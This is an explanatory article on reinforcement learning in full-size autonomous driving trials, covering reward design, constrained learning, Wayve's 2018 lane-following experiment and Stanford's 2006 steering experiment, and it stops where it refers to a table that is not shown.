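# Reinforcement learning in on-road autonomous driving trials and its limited role in industry

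## What does it mean for a car to learn by reinforcement?

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program improves at a task by trial and error. The program tries an action, receives a score for the result, and shifts its behaviour toward whatever scored well. Programs trained this way play Go and chess better than any human. They can lose games harmlessly while they learn, but a car that makes a mistake may run off the road. Only a few experiments have let a full-size car learn while it drove, always with a person on board ready to take over. The best known is the 2018 trial by the British company Wayve. Companies that use RL for driving today mostly train the program in simulation and then put the trained version on the road.

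### A car keeping its lane

In a car whose only job is to stay in its lane on a quiet road, software reads the sensors and sets the steering and speed several times a second. RL researchers describe this kind of problem as a Markov decision process. *Learning to Drive in a Day* (Kendall, Hawke and colleagues, 2018), the paper on Wayve's trial, describes lane-following this way.

The *state* is the information the software has at one instant, here an image from a forward camera, the car's speed and its steering angle. The *action* is a new steering angle and a target speed. The *reward* is a single number given after each step. Here it is the forward speed, so the rewards of a whole drive add up to the distance covered. The *policy* is the function, usually a neural network, that turns the state into an action, and learning means changing the network's parameters. An *episode* is one uninterrupted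 attempt at the task, from a start state to a stop. In this example, it stops when the car breaks a traffic rule, for instance by leaving its lane. The reward does not measure lane keeping directly, but a car that leaves its lane after 20 metres gets no reward for the distance it might have driven afterwards.

"Markov" means that the current state and action are enough to predict what comes next, without the history. A single camera image only roughly meets this condition because it can't show, for example, a child behind a parked van. Kendall and colleagues judged a single image good enough for lane-keeping on an empty road.

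The training algorithm searches for the policy π with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^{t}\, r_{t+1}\right]$$

Here *T* is the number of steps in the episode and *r* is the reward after each step. The symbol 𝔼 stands for an average over everything that can vary from one drive to the next, such as the starting position, the light or the other traffic. The *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much a later reward counts. With γ at 0.9, a metre gained 20 steps from now counts about 0.12 times as much as a metre gained now; with γ at 0.99, it counts about 0.82 times as much. If the software acts ten times a second, 20 steps is two seconds. Kiran, Sobh and colleagues (2020) point out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* that a low γ produces short-sighted behaviour. This may be good enough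 for holding a lane, but not for a merge, where the driver has to give up speed now for a gap that opens later.

### Copying a human driver

A more obvious way to get a driving policy is to record people driving and train a network to do what they did. This is called imitation learning. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, the network learns to predict from a camera image how the human steered. Nobody has to write a reward function or let an untrained network steer, because a human drives while the data is collected. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, name these as the reasons researchers often prefer imitation to RL, and they trace the use of imitation learning in driving back to 1988.

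Errors can build up once the copied policy drives the car. Competent drivers stay near the middle of the lane, so the recordings contain very few images from a car half a metre off centre and pointing at the verge. If the network steers slightly too far right, the next image differs a little from anything in the data, the next steering command is a little worse, and the car drifts further into views that are missing from the recordings. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning (2020)* points out that in a state the demonstrations never reached, the algorithm has no information about what the expert would have done, so the policy's action there is arbitrary.

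*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed how fast such errors can accumulate. Suppose the policy picks a wrong action with probability ε in the situations the expert meets. If each error affected only its own step, a drive of *T* steps would contain about *T*ε errors. But one early error can cause errors at every later step. The first error may happen at any of *T* steps, each with probability ε, and can affect up to *T* steps, which gives a worst case of *T*²ε. With one error per thousand steps and a drive of 100 steps, the expected number of errors is 0.1 if each affects only its own step, and 10 in the worst case.

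The quadratic figure is a worst case, and later work has found both slower and faster growth. Foster and colleagues proved that with a consistent expert, a single network reused at every step, and the right training loss, the error grows only linearly. That result helps when the policy chooses among a few discrete moves. Steering is continuous, and *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) constructs systems in which the copied policy's error grows exponentially with the length of the task, even though the systems themselves damp out disturbances. The result covers every method that learns only from recordings, as long as the policy it produces is smooth and simple. Policies that commit to several actions at once can avoid this growth, as can policies trained on demonstrations that spread widely enough around the usual path.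 The theorem shows that such systems exist, but not that a car in a lane is one of them.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proposed a fix that stays within imitation learning, called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The learned policy drives, an expert labels each state it reaches with the right action, and the network trains again on all the data collected so far. After enough rounds, the data include the off-centre views. The number of mistakes then grows only linearly with the length of the drive, provided the expert could have recovered from any single error within a few steps. An expert could do so from half a metre off centre, but not from a ditch. DAgger also requires an expert to label each round of driving and a partly trained policy to control the car.

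### Trial and error

RL deals with drift more directly because the policy's own driving supplies the training data. If the car wanders to the right, the off-centre images go into the training set along with what happened next, so no human needs to demonstrate the correction. Kendall and colleagues give this as a main reason for using RL on cars, since nobody can record an expert in every situation a car may meet.

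Many RL methods work by keeping an estimate, written *Q*(*s*, *a*), of the total discounted reward to expect after taking action *a* in state *s*. In the method called Q-learning, each step of driving corrects the estimate a little:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\right]$$

The bracket is the difference between the old estimate and a better-informed one, which is the reward *r* just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state *s*′. The learning rate α sets how far the old estimate moves toward the new one. Say the car is close to the right-hand line. If it goes straight, it travels one more metre before the episode ends, while steering left gives it thirty more metres. After a few attempts the estimate for "steer left" exceeds the estimate for "go straight", and the policy changes to favour steering left. When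 steering is continuous, the algorithm cannot compare every angle, so a common design trains a second network to output the action with the highest estimate.

This learning works only if the car at some point steers left near the right-hand line. A policy that always repeats its current best guess produces no evidence about the alternatives. RL therefore needs *exploration*, which means trying actions the current policy would not choose in order to learn from their results. Kiran and colleagues describe the simplest method, in which the car takes a random action a small fraction of the time and the best-known action otherwise. Random jumps in steering would be violent, so researchers commonly add smoothly varying noise to the policy's output. Wider noise covers more situations, but it also makes the car harder to anticipate for a safety driver, a trained person on board who can take control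 at once.

Reinforcement learning (RL) requires trying untested actions, which takes computing time in a simulator but can cause a crash on a road. Much of deep RL developed on the assumption that a program may try anything while it learns. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, objected that this may be unacceptable for machines working near people. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) goes further and calls learning from collisions an "insurmountable barrier" to training in the real world. That seems too strong, since a person can stop an attempt before the crash, but it is a fair description of ordinary RL with nobody watching. The same work includes an experiment that removed the collision penalty from the reward, leaving other signals to steer the policy away from danger. The policy learned to avoid severe collisions better than the rival methods did, but it still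 had collisions during training, which would have been real crashes if a car had trained this way on a street.

### Where the policy learns and where it drives

A car that "uses reinforcement learning" on public roads may have learned its driving policy there, or it may be using a policy it learned elsewhere. The car can learn a policy in simulation, on a closed course or on a public road, and then use the finished policy in any of those places.

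A *frozen policy* is one whose parameters do not change while it drives. Engineers can train a policy with RL over millions of simulated kilometres, freeze it and install it in a car that drives in city traffic. The car learns nothing on the road, and its network responds to the same input in the same way each time. In *on-road learning*, the policy updates during the trial from its own driving in a real vehicle. The same car can switch between the two on the same road. Kendall and colleagues separated "train" runs, with exploration noise and network updates, from "test" runs, in which the policy only drove.

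A company can learn from the road without its cars learning as they drive. It may record their drives, retrain the policy on its own computers and send out a new version the next month. Each car drives with a frozen policy until the update, which avoids the risks of exploring in traffic that come with on-road learning. Engineers can also test the new version before any car uses it.

The word "self-driving" causes similar confusion because people use it for both driver assistance and automated driving, either of which can use a learned policy. With driver assistance, the car may steer and brake, but the person at the wheel is still the driver and must watch the road throughout. With automated driving, the system does all the driving under the conditions its makers designed it for, and nobody inside has to supervise it, although a safety driver usually does during testing.

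### Three ways to limit a learning controller

Engineers can limit what a learned policy does by adding a constraint to the training objective or a penalty to the reward, or by overriding the policy from outside.

A constraint keeps safety in a separate account. Besides the reward, the engineers define a cost, such as 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, and a budget *d* for it:

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

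*J*<sub>R</sub> is the expected discounted reward from before, and *J*<sub>C</sub> is the same sum for costs. Researchers call this a constrained Markov decision process. In an exercise in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning (2026)*, one policy has a return of 90 and a cost of 12, another has a return of 70 and a cost of 5, and the cost budget is 8. Ordinary RL would choose the first policy for its higher return, but that policy exceeds the budget, so the constrained version chooses the second.

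*CRLLK* (Gao, Singh and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to lane-keeping. The aim is to maximise the distance travelled within limits on collisions and on the average deviation from the lane centre. The algorithm multiplies each cost by a weight and subtracts the result from the reward. The usual rule for such weights raises them while the cost is over its limit and lowers them while it is under, so engineers don't have to search at length for the right values. On a simulated loop with a limit of 0.02 collisions per episode, the two versions of the method came out at 0.17 and 0.05, compared with 0.38 and 0.34 for RL with a fixed reward. The constraint clearly helped, but both versions still exceeded the collision limit.

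Meeting the limit would not have made every drive safe either, because it applies to an average, and 0.02 allows one collision in fifty episodes. The weights also adjust only after the costs have been measured, so policies during training can break a limit that the final one meets. Achiam and colleagues designed their algorithm to keep every intermediate policy close to the limit, and tested it on simulated walking robots. On a real car, exceeding the limit even slightly could mean more collisions.

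A simpler method is to subtract a fixed number of points for a crash and leave the rest of the reward unchanged, but the number is hard to choose. Suppose a car earns one point per metre on a 1,000-metre trip and loses 100 points if it crashes. It scores 400 if it crashes halfway and 0 if it stays parked. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) made this comparison for nine published reward functions, one of them for a racing game. Seven gave the drive that ended in a crash a higher score than staying parked. The researchers also calculated how often a policy could crash before staying parked would score better. All nine reward functions allowed crashes at least as often as the researchers' rough estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the US.

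Engineers can respond by raising the penalty, and *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning (2024)* describes designs that scale it with the speed at impact. But under a very heavy penalty, a policy that still drives badly scores best by not moving, and training can get stuck there. In the textbook example, if each unit of cost takes *w* points off the return, the cautious policy scores higher only when *w* is above about 2.9, and the penalty method gives the engineer no way to know that number in advance.

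An override changes the policy's output without changing the policy itself. For example, if the policy outputs a speed of 60 km/h, a few lines of fixed code can cap it at 40. Such code is called a *failsafe wrapper*. More elaborate versions compute the smallest change that makes an action acceptable. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework (2026)* describes a "safety layer" that predicts the cost of the proposed action and, if the prediction is over the limit, substitutes the nearest action that stays under it. The prediction comes from a learned model, so the safety layer can fail if that model is wrong. A safety driver can also override the policy by taking the wheel.

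Unlike a constraint or a penalty, an override can stop a bad action on the first attempt, before the policy has learned anything. But it complicates learning, because the car may not carry out the action the policy proposed. If the policy proposes a sharp right and the code steers straight instead, the safe metres that follow are the result of steering straight. Training has to record the action the car carried out, or the estimated value of a sharp right will rise.

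## How did Wayve's car learn to follow a lane in 2018?

In 2018, Kendall and colleagues at Wayve put a small electric car on a 250-metre stretch of private road and let a neural network with initially random parameters control its steering and speed. A safety driver, the main override, took over whenever the car strayed too far from its lane to recover. In the best run, the car trained for 11 episodes over 15 minutes and then drove the whole stretch without help. They presented this as the first use of deep RL, meaning RL with many-layered neural networks, on a full-size autonomous car. In a 2007 experiment, a real car had already learned to follow a GPS track, but without camera images.

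### The car and the road

The car was a Renault Twizy, a two-seater that weighs 500 kg and can reach 80 km/h. Wayve added electric motors to work the steering and the brake, and electronics that imitated the position of the accelerator. One camera faced forward from the front of the roof. All the computing, including training, ran on an onboard NVIDIA Drive PX2, a computer made for cars. The technology site New Atlas described the road as a narrow, gently curving lane. Wayve had grown out of Kendall's doctoral research at Cambridge the year before. In *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world*, a 2025 Ingenia profile, he recalls the team as "very scrappy in prototyping".

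Ten times a second, the network produced a steering command between −1 and 1 and a target speed in km/h. A conventional controller, running a hundred times a second, adjusted the throttle to reach that speed, so the network did not have to learn how hard to press the accelerator.

The network was small, with 10,000 parameters according to NVIDIA's *Teaching a Self-Driving Car to Follow a Lane in Under 20 Minutes* (2018). Its first four layers were convolutional, meaning that each slid small filters over the image to pick out patterns such as edges. Each layer had 16 filters of 3 × 3 pixels that moved two pixels at a time, which roughly halved the image's width and height. Together, the four layers cut both to about a sixteenth. The software combined the result with the speed and steering angle and passed everything through a layer of eight units to the output.

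### Actor and critic

Wayve used an algorithm called deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG). *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues, 2015) introduced it to extend deep Q-learning to continuous actions such as a steering angle. Kendall's team chose DDPG because they wanted to show that a standard algorithm could learn to follow a lane without any changes made for driving.

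DDPG trains two networks together. The *actor* is the policy, and the *critic* estimates *Q* for a given state and action. In Wayve's version, the two shared the four convolutional layers and had separate final layers.

After each step, the software stores a record called a *transition*. It holds the state *s*, the action *a*, the reward *r*, the next state *s*′ and a flag *d*, which is 1 if the episode ended there and 0 if it went on. Training adjusts the critic to make this error small:

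$$L = \Big(Q(s,a) - \big[\, r + \gamma\,(1-d)\,\bar{Q}(s',\bar{\pi}(s')) \,\big]\Big)^2$$

The expression in square brackets is the target. It is the same as in Q-learning, except that the actor chooses the next action and the factor (1 − *d*) removes the value of the next state when the episode is over. Suppose the car is moving at 2 metres per second, so *r* is 2, and the critic's estimate for the current action is 15. If the drive continues and the next state is worth 12, the target is 2 + 0.9 × 12 = 12.8, so the estimate is 2.2 too high. If the safety driver takes over, the target is 2 and the estimate is 13 too high.

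The bars over *Q* and π mark slow-moving copies of the critic and the actor. Without these copies, every correction to the critic would also move its target, which can make training unstable. *LExCI* (2023), which presents a framework for running RL on embedded computers, describes the standard way to update them: at each step, the copies' parameters move a small fraction of the way toward those of the current networks.

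The actor learns from the critic's estimates. For each stored state, the software computes how the critic's estimate would change if the actor steered slightly further left or right, then adjusts the actor's parameters to raise the estimate. The actor can only be as good as these estimates allow, and they are uninformative at first because the critic also starts with random parameters.

### Replaying the surprising moments

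A single car collects data slowly, so DDPG stores transitions in a buffer and trains on random batches from it, using each transition many times. Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015), in *Prioritized Experience Replay*, give two reasons for this. Consecutive moments are so alike that training on them in order disrupts the usual learning methods, and a program that discards each moment after one update soon forgets rare events.

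Their own contribution was to replay surprising transitions more often, measuring surprise by the gap between the critic's estimate and its target. Wayve's software drew transitions with probability proportional to this gap. In the example above, the gap is about six times as large at the intervention as at the ordinary step, so the software would replay the intervention about six times as often. It gave new transitions top priority so that each was used at least once.

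Schaul and colleagues showed the benefit on an artificial task in which a program must choose correctly between two actions *n* times in a row. One wrong choice ends the attempt, and the only reward comes at the end. When *n* is 10, random choices succeed once in 1,024 attempts, so the buffer fills with nearly identical failures. Replaying the most surprising transitions first greatly reduced the number of updates the program needed. The method also beat uniform replay in 41 of 49 Atari games. However, the team warned that surprise can be a poor guide when rewards are noisy. A safety driver adds some of this noise, since no one takes over at exactly the same point every time.

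Between episodes, Wayve's software ran 250 optimisation steps on batches of 64 transitions, making 16,000 draws from the buffer. In its best run, the car covered only 195.5 metres during training. If it averaged 5 km/h, that is about 140 seconds of driving, or 1,400 transitions at ten per second. A single break near the end of training would then have replayed each transition about 11 times on average. The standard Atari program that Schaul and colleagues started from replayed each transition about eight times over its whole training. Heavy replay suits a real car because extra computation is easier to obtain than extra driving, which needs a person on board.

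### Noise on the controls

Wayve's exploration noise came from an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process, which drifts and keeps returning to its average:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \theta(\mu - x_t) + \sigma\,\epsilon_t$$

Here *x* is the noise at each step, μ is its average, and θ sets how strongly it returns to that average. The last term is a new random value, drawn from a normal distribution and scaled by σ. In simulation, Wayve settled on 0.6 for θ and 0.4 for σ, so each step kept 40% of the previous deviation and added a new random value. The standard deviation of this noise is about 0.44, which is large if it applies to steering scaled from −1 to 1. For the Twizy, the team adjusted the noise until the real car behaved much as the simulated one had. They also considered the safety driver's comfort, since noise that returns quickly to its average is easier to anticipate.

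The noise was also meant to halve in strength every 250 episodes. The longer of the two reported training runs lasted only 35 episodes, so at that rate the noise still had more than 90% of its initial strength at the end. Wayve therefore needed separate drives without noise to test how well the policy could drive.

### Compressing the camera image

Wayve trained the car in two ways. In one, the actor and critic learned directly from the pixels. In the other, they learned from a compressed version of the image made by a *variational autoencoder*, which Kingma and Welling introduced in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013).

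An autoencoder consists of two networks. The encoder turns an image *x* into a much shorter list of numbers *z*, and the decoder tries to rebuild the image from that list. Wayve trained both to minimise a loss with two terms, which in simplified form is:

$$L_{\text{VAE}} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\Vert\,p(z)\big)$$

The first term is the squared difference between the original image and the rebuilt one, *x̂*. It is small only if *z* keeps most of what the image looked like. The encoder gives a bell-shaped distribution of possible codes for each image, *q*(*z*|*x*), and the second term measures how far that distribution is from a fixed reference distribution, *p*(*z*). The tutorial *From the Expectation Maximisation Algorithm to Autoencoded Variational Bayes* (2020) calls the second term regularisation. It discourages the encoder from giving every image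 its own isolated code, which would help little with a new image.

Wayve trained the autoencoder on board, starting with images from five episodes of purely random driving. The autoencoder probably helped because rewards carry little information about images. A network that learns from pixels by reward alone has to learn what a lane edge looks like from a few interventions and a record of the car's speed. An autoencoder learns from every pixel of every image, without needing a reward. But its training doesn't give lane edges priority over hedges, so it may use much of its compressed code on scenery that doesn't matter for steering. Kendall's team saw this limit and wrote that the reward and the ends of episodes should help determine what the code keeps.

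### Forward speed as the reward

The reward was forward speed, and an episode ended when the automation disengaged or the car went faster than 10 km/h. The safety driver could disengage the automation by using the brake, accelerator or steering wheel, by switching it off, or by pressing an emergency stop.

Designers of driving games had used more detailed rewards, such as ones based on the car's angle to the lane, which a game can compute exactly but a real car would need a lane detector to estimate. Kendall and colleagues objected that a policy trained on such a reward can be only as good as the human intuition behind it. Their own reward needed no map or lane detector, because the safety driver judged when the car had strayed too far from the lane.

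The reward was the car's forward speed, with no penalty term, so a mistake only lost the car the distance it could otherwise have gone on to cover. New Atlas and the trade site Tech Monitor both wrote, inaccurately, that the algorithm "penalised" the car for mistakes. NVIDIA wrote that the network's only feedback came when the safety driver took over, which leaves out the speed. Without the speed reward, the car could have avoided every intervention by staying parked.

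Kendall's team wrote that the value of a state corresponds to the average distance the car will travel before it breaks a rule. This is only loosely true with their discount factor of 0.9. At a steady speed, a drive that never ends has a value of ten times the reward for one step. If each step lasts a tenth of a second, that equals the reward for one second of driving, or 2.8 metres at 10 km/h. A drive that will end in two seconds has 88% of that value, and one that will end in five seconds has 99.5%. The critic's estimates are therefore almost the same for a perfect drive and for one that leaves the road after 14 metres. In a gently curving lane at this speed, most steering errors have consequences within a second or two, so the short horizon was good enough.

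### Train, test, undo, done

A simulator can return the car to the start instantly, but on a real road someone has to drive it back. Wayve organised the training around the safety driver, who did this and chose the next task from a set of four.

*Train* ran an episode with noise and then updated the networks, except during the first few episodes, when the software only collected data. *Test* ran the frozen policy without noise. *Undo* discarded the last episode and restored the networks to their state before it. *Done* ended the session.

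The team needed *undo* because an episode could end for reasons unrelated to the car's driving. A common example was another driver wanting to use the private road. *Undo* let the team keep such episodes out of the training data. Otherwise, the software would have recorded that a car in the middle of its lane can suddenly lose all its future reward.

The updates ran while the safety driver brought the car back to the centre of the lane. The 250 optimisation steps took about 25 seconds and repositioning the car took about 10, so the team waited roughly another 15 seconds per episode. They continued training until the reward in the test runs stopped rising.

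### What Wayve tuned in its simulator

Before the road trial, Wayve built its own simulator with the game engine Unreal Engine 4. The simulator randomly generated country roads, with a new layout, surface and lane markings for each episode. The simulated car learned to follow the lane from raw images within 10 episodes, and the autoencoder made little difference.

The researchers used the simulator to choose the learning rates, the number of optimisation steps between episodes, the discount factor and the noise settings. They also tried a policy that picked from a few fixed actions, but it drove jerkily, so they kept continuous steering. Strict rules for ending an episode, which stopped the car early, produced better policies than lenient ones.

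Wayve's *Learned urban driving* (2019) says that the car learned to follow a lane "from scratch" in the trial. That is accurate for the network, which began on the road with random parameters rather than a policy transferred from the simulator. However, Wayve did transfer the settings from the simulator, and the 15 minutes do not include the time spent finding them. Searching for a good learning rate on the Twizy would have taken many more drives with a safety driver.

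### The results

Kendall's team compared the two learned policies with two simple ones. The random policy produced only exploration noise, and the "zero" policy drove straight at a constant speed.

| Policy | Training episodes | Training distance | Training time | Metres per disengagement in test | Disengagements in test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | none | none | none | 7.35 | 34 |
| Straight ahead | none | none | none | 22.7 | 11 |
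| RL from pixels | 35 | 298.8 m | 37 min | 143.2 | 1 |
| RL with autoencoder | 11 | 195.5 m | 15 min | no disengagement | 0 |

Multiplying the last two columns gives 250 metres for both simple policies, so each result appears to come from a single trip along the road. The car that drove straight ahead needed help 11 times on its trip, which means the lane was curved enough, or the car unsteady enough, that a policy had to steer to reach the end.

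Both learned policies did far better. The one that learned from pixels had one disengagement, and the one with the autoencoder, trained on less than a third as many episodes, had none. The autoencoder had made little difference in the simulator, and Kendall's team attributed its greater benefit on the real car to the greater visual complexity of the real world. If they are right, engineers who use a visually simple simulator can misjudge which parts of a design matter, even when the settings they find there work well on the road.

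With the autoencoder, the car drove 195.5 metres in training, which is less than the length of the road. If that figure covers all 11 episodes, the car drove at least 54 metres of its test trip on road it had not driven in training, so it can't simply have memorised the steering commands for the whole route. But those metres were in the same lane and probably had much the same surface and verges as the rest.

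### How much the trial proves

The trial is good evidence that a standard RL algorithm can learn to steer a real car from a camera image within minutes. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since the random policy failed 34 times on the same road. But the team trained and tested the car on only one road. The simulated task was harder in that respect, because each episode used a new road. The car might have learned to follow lanes in general or only this one, and a test on a second road would have helped to tell which.

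Kendall and colleagues reported each model's best performance but not how many training runs they made. RL results can vary widely between runs, so an average run may have taken longer or ended with a worse policy. The tests also produced too little data to rank the two learned policies. If the policy trained with the autoencoder needed an intervention every 143 metres on average, like the one trained from pixels, and interventions came at random, it would still have about a 17% chance of completing 250 metres without one. The training results are stronger evidence for the autoencoder, because the policy trained with it needed 11 episodes compared with 35, though these numbers also come from the best runs.

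The comparison policies were also easy to beat. The researchers did not road-test a conventional lane-keeping system, or a network trained to copy a human driver on the same stretch. The results therefore show that trial and error worked, but not whether it was a better way to learn this task than imitation.

The conditions were also mild, with no traffic, junctions or pedestrians. At 10 km/h the car covers less than three metres in a second, which gives a safety driver time to react to a bad steering command. At 50 km/h it would cover nearly 14 metres in a second, and an exploratory swerve could put it off the road before anyone could take the wheel.

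Kendall's team expected the method to extend to harder driving with more data, more vehicles and larger networks, but they described problems with their reward. It contains no navigation goal, so a car at a junction would earn as much for taking the wrong road as for taking the correct one. It may also favour avoiding difficult manoeuvres. In the UK, for example, a right turn usually crosses oncoming traffic, so a car that never turned right could travel further between interventions. The researchers suggested making the reward depend on a route command, so that the car could no longer earn more by avoiding the turn. They also expected the training signal to weaken as the car improved and interventions became rarer.

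A single camera image would also not be enough in traffic, where the car would need to know how other vehicles are moving. Kendall's team concluded that a good driving model would have to use earlier observations as well as the current one.

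## What other full-size vehicles have learned while driving?

In 2006, twelve years before Wayve's trial, a car at Stanford University learned to steer along a set path in less than 20 minutes of driving. Martin Riedmiller, a German machine-learning researcher, ran the experiment while visiting Sebastian Thrun's laboratory there. *Learning to drive a real car in 20 minutes* (Riedmiller, Montemerlo and Dahlkamp, 2007) describes the results. Other researchers have since built driving systems that improve with data from a car's own trips, but it is often hard to tell whether the car learned as it drove or the researchers retrained the policy afterwards.

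### The 2006 steering experiment

The Stanford car followed a path given as GPS positions, with no obstacles around it. The neural network controlled only the steering, and it used six inputs to choose how far to turn the wheel. Riedmiller's slides for a later talk, *Neural Reinforcement Learning for Control*, list them as the car's distance from the path, how fast that distance was changing, the speed of the rear wheels, the error in the car's heading, how well its rate of turning matched the path, and the current angle of the steering wheel. None of the inputs came from a camera, so the car had no way to detect a lane marking or a pedestrian.

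Riedmiller used costs instead of rewards, so the best policy was the one with the lowest total. The cost of each step was:

$$c(s,u) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } |e| < 0.05 \text{ m and } u = 0 \\ 0.01 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here *e* is the distance from the path and *u* is the change in the steering angle. A step carried no penalty only if the car was within 5 cm of the path and the network did not change the steering angle. The second condition discouraged constant small corrections. If the car strayed more than half a metre from the path, the attempt counted as a failure and received a penalty of 1.

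Suppose the car is 30 cm to the right of the path, and each step adds a penalty of 0.01. Steering back in 20 steps gives a total of 0.20, much less than the 1.05 for holding course and reaching the half-metre limit after 5 steps, which includes a penalty of 1 for failure. But the failure penalty equals only 100 ordinary steps, so if getting back took longer than that, the policy would do better to give up. Riedmiller therefore advises setting the penalty for failure above the highest total penalty of any successful attempt.

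The policy could not avoid failure by staying parked, because the network had no control over the speed.

Four people rode in the car, and a second controller served as a fallback during the learning phases, presumably to bring the car back when it strayed too far. Riedmiller reports that the car eventually steered without failures and "reasonably" smoothly. His slides don't include the speed or the type of ground, so it is hard to judge how difficult the task was. A steering error grows to half a metre much sooner in a fast car.

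### Getting more from 20 minutes of driving

Like Wayve's software, Riedmiller's method, called neural fitted Q iteration (NFQ), stores transitions and reuses them, but it trains on all of them together instead of on random batches. For each stored transition *i*, it computes a target:

$$\hat{Q}_i = c_i + \gamma \min_{a} Q_k(s'_i, a)$$

This is the Q-learning target from before, with a minimum instead of a maximum because lower costs are better. The network then trains on the whole set of targets until its outputs match them as closely as possible. The result is the next estimate, *Q*<sub>*k*+1</sub>, which is used to compute new targets for another round.

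With each round, the network can learn about actions one step earlier. After the first round, it can learn that it should avoid an action that immediately takes the car over the half-metre limit. After the second, it can learn the same about the action before that. After ten rounds, it can therefore learn to avoid a failure ten steps ahead, without any further driving.

Riedmiller tested NFQ on a standard problem in which a program moves a cart back and forth to balance a pole on it and bring the cart to a target position. NFQ needed 197 attempts on average, or just under five minutes of interaction, to find its first successful policy. He gives figures of more than 100,000 attempts for an older method with two neural networks and more than two million for Q-learning with a table of values. At ten seconds per attempt, two million attempts would take a car more than seven months of non-stop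 driving.

Path following raised another difficulty because the task has no natural end. Each training target is the cost of one step plus the network's own estimate for the next state. No final state fixes the true value, and costs are never negative, so errors tend to push the estimates up. Riedmiller found that they could keep rising until every state looked about as bad as a failure. One of his two remedies was to add made-up training examples with a target of zero. In such an example, the car could be exactly on the path, pointing the right way, with no change to the steering. The other remedy was to subtract the lowest target in the data from all the targets, which works even if the engineer does not know a good state in advance.

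### Was Wayve first?

Wayve made a broader claim in public than in its paper. In a post that Tech Monitor quoted, the company called its trial the "first example where an autonomous car has learnt online". The Stanford experiment contradicts this because its car also learned on board while driving. In the paper, Kendall and colleagues cited that experiment as the closest earlier work and claimed only the first use of deep RL on a full-size autonomous car. They based this claim on Wayve's use of deep learning, camera images and a sparse reward, which gives feedback only rarely.

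The strongest argument for Wayve's claim is that its network learned from camera images. The Stanford software received the car's distance from the path as a number, while Wayve's network had to learn from pixels what a lane looked like and where the car was in it. Wayve's network controlled speed as well as steering.

The networks differ less in depth than the word "deep" suggests. Riedmiller's car also used a neural network to estimate *Q*. The NFQ networks he describes for other tasks are much smaller than Wayve's, with two hidden layers of at most 20 units each, but they work on the same principle.

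Wayve's car received a reward at every step, namely its speed. Kendall's team still called this reward sparse, and called the Stanford reward dense because it depended on the tracking error at every step. Only the information about steering was sparse in Wayve's reward, because until the safety driver took over, a car heading for the verge received as much reward as one travelling at the same speed in the middle of the lane.

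Sascha Lange and Riedmiller had trained a toy race car from raw camera pixels by 2010. Wayve's trial therefore has a good claim to be the first in which a full-size car learned to drive from images by RL, but it was not the first in which a car learned by RL on board.

### Learning from one drive for the next

In 2007, Riedmiller's group used NFQ to teach a soccer robot to dribble. The robot first spent about 15 minutes making 100 attempts with random movements. The researchers then trained the network offline for about three hours, let the robot make another 100 attempts with the new policy, and trained for another three hours. The robot's team used the resulting policy when it won the RoboCup world championship that year. All the data came from a real robot, but the policy did not change during either round of attempts.

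Cao, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) at Tsinghua University in Beijing applied RL to a full-size car in *Continuous improvement of self-driving cars using dynamic confidence-aware reinforcement learning*. Because more training can make a policy worse, their system defaults to an existing self-driving policy and uses the learned policy only where the data give enough confidence that it will do at least as well.

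Suppose the default policy scores 60 on average when merging onto a motorway. After a few merges, the learned policy's estimated score is 70, but with so little data its true score could be as low as 50, so the car keeps using the default. After many more merges, the lowest plausible score rises to 65, and the car switches to the learned policy. With this rule, more data should improve the driving or leave it unchanged, as long as the estimate of the lowest plausible score is right. In rare situations, however, the car may rely on the default for a long time because it has little data to learn from.

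Cao and colleagues tested the system in simulation and on an experimental vehicle, and demonstrated it at the 2022 Winter Olympics in Beijing. They report that it matched or outperformed the default policy at every stage.

It is unclear whether the car learned while it was moving. Cao and colleagues write that the system improves with "data collected during driving", which would be true whether the software updated the policy on the road or the researchers did so between trips. Xinhua's *Chinese scientists develop new method to guarantee self-driving safety* described vehicles that "self-learn while driving" and mentioned road tests, but not when the updates happened. Yang Diange, who led the team, told Xinhua that larger tests on open roads were still to come. The work is evidence that RL can use data from a real car, but it is not a confirmed case of on-road learning.

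Similar doubts apply to *A Safe Self-evolution Algorithm for Autonomous Driving Based on Data-Driven Risk Quantification* (2024), which addresses the conflict between protecting a car and letting it learn. If a safety system blocks every action that looks risky, the policy cannot learn which of those actions were acceptable. The paper's method estimates risk from data and lets engineers adjust the safety limit so that the policy can still improve. The paper reports experiments in simulation and with a real vehicle, but testing a "self-evolution" algorithm in a real vehicle does not necessarily mean that the policy evolved there.

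Researchers have also developed a way to learn from robotaxi disengagements after they happen. Their software first checks whether the car was in a situation unlike those in its training data. If it was, the policy trains by trial and error in imagined variations of that situation, rather than on the road. If not, the software treats the disengagement as a one-off and leaves the policy unchanged.

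### How many trials took place on public roads?

A search of work published up to October 2026 found no trial in which a full-size car clearly updated its policy from its own driving on a public road. Companies may have run such trials without publishing them. It is also uncertain exactly where the Stanford experiment took place. In the table below, a dash marks a detail missing from Riedmiller's slides or from the public summaries of the Tsinghua work.

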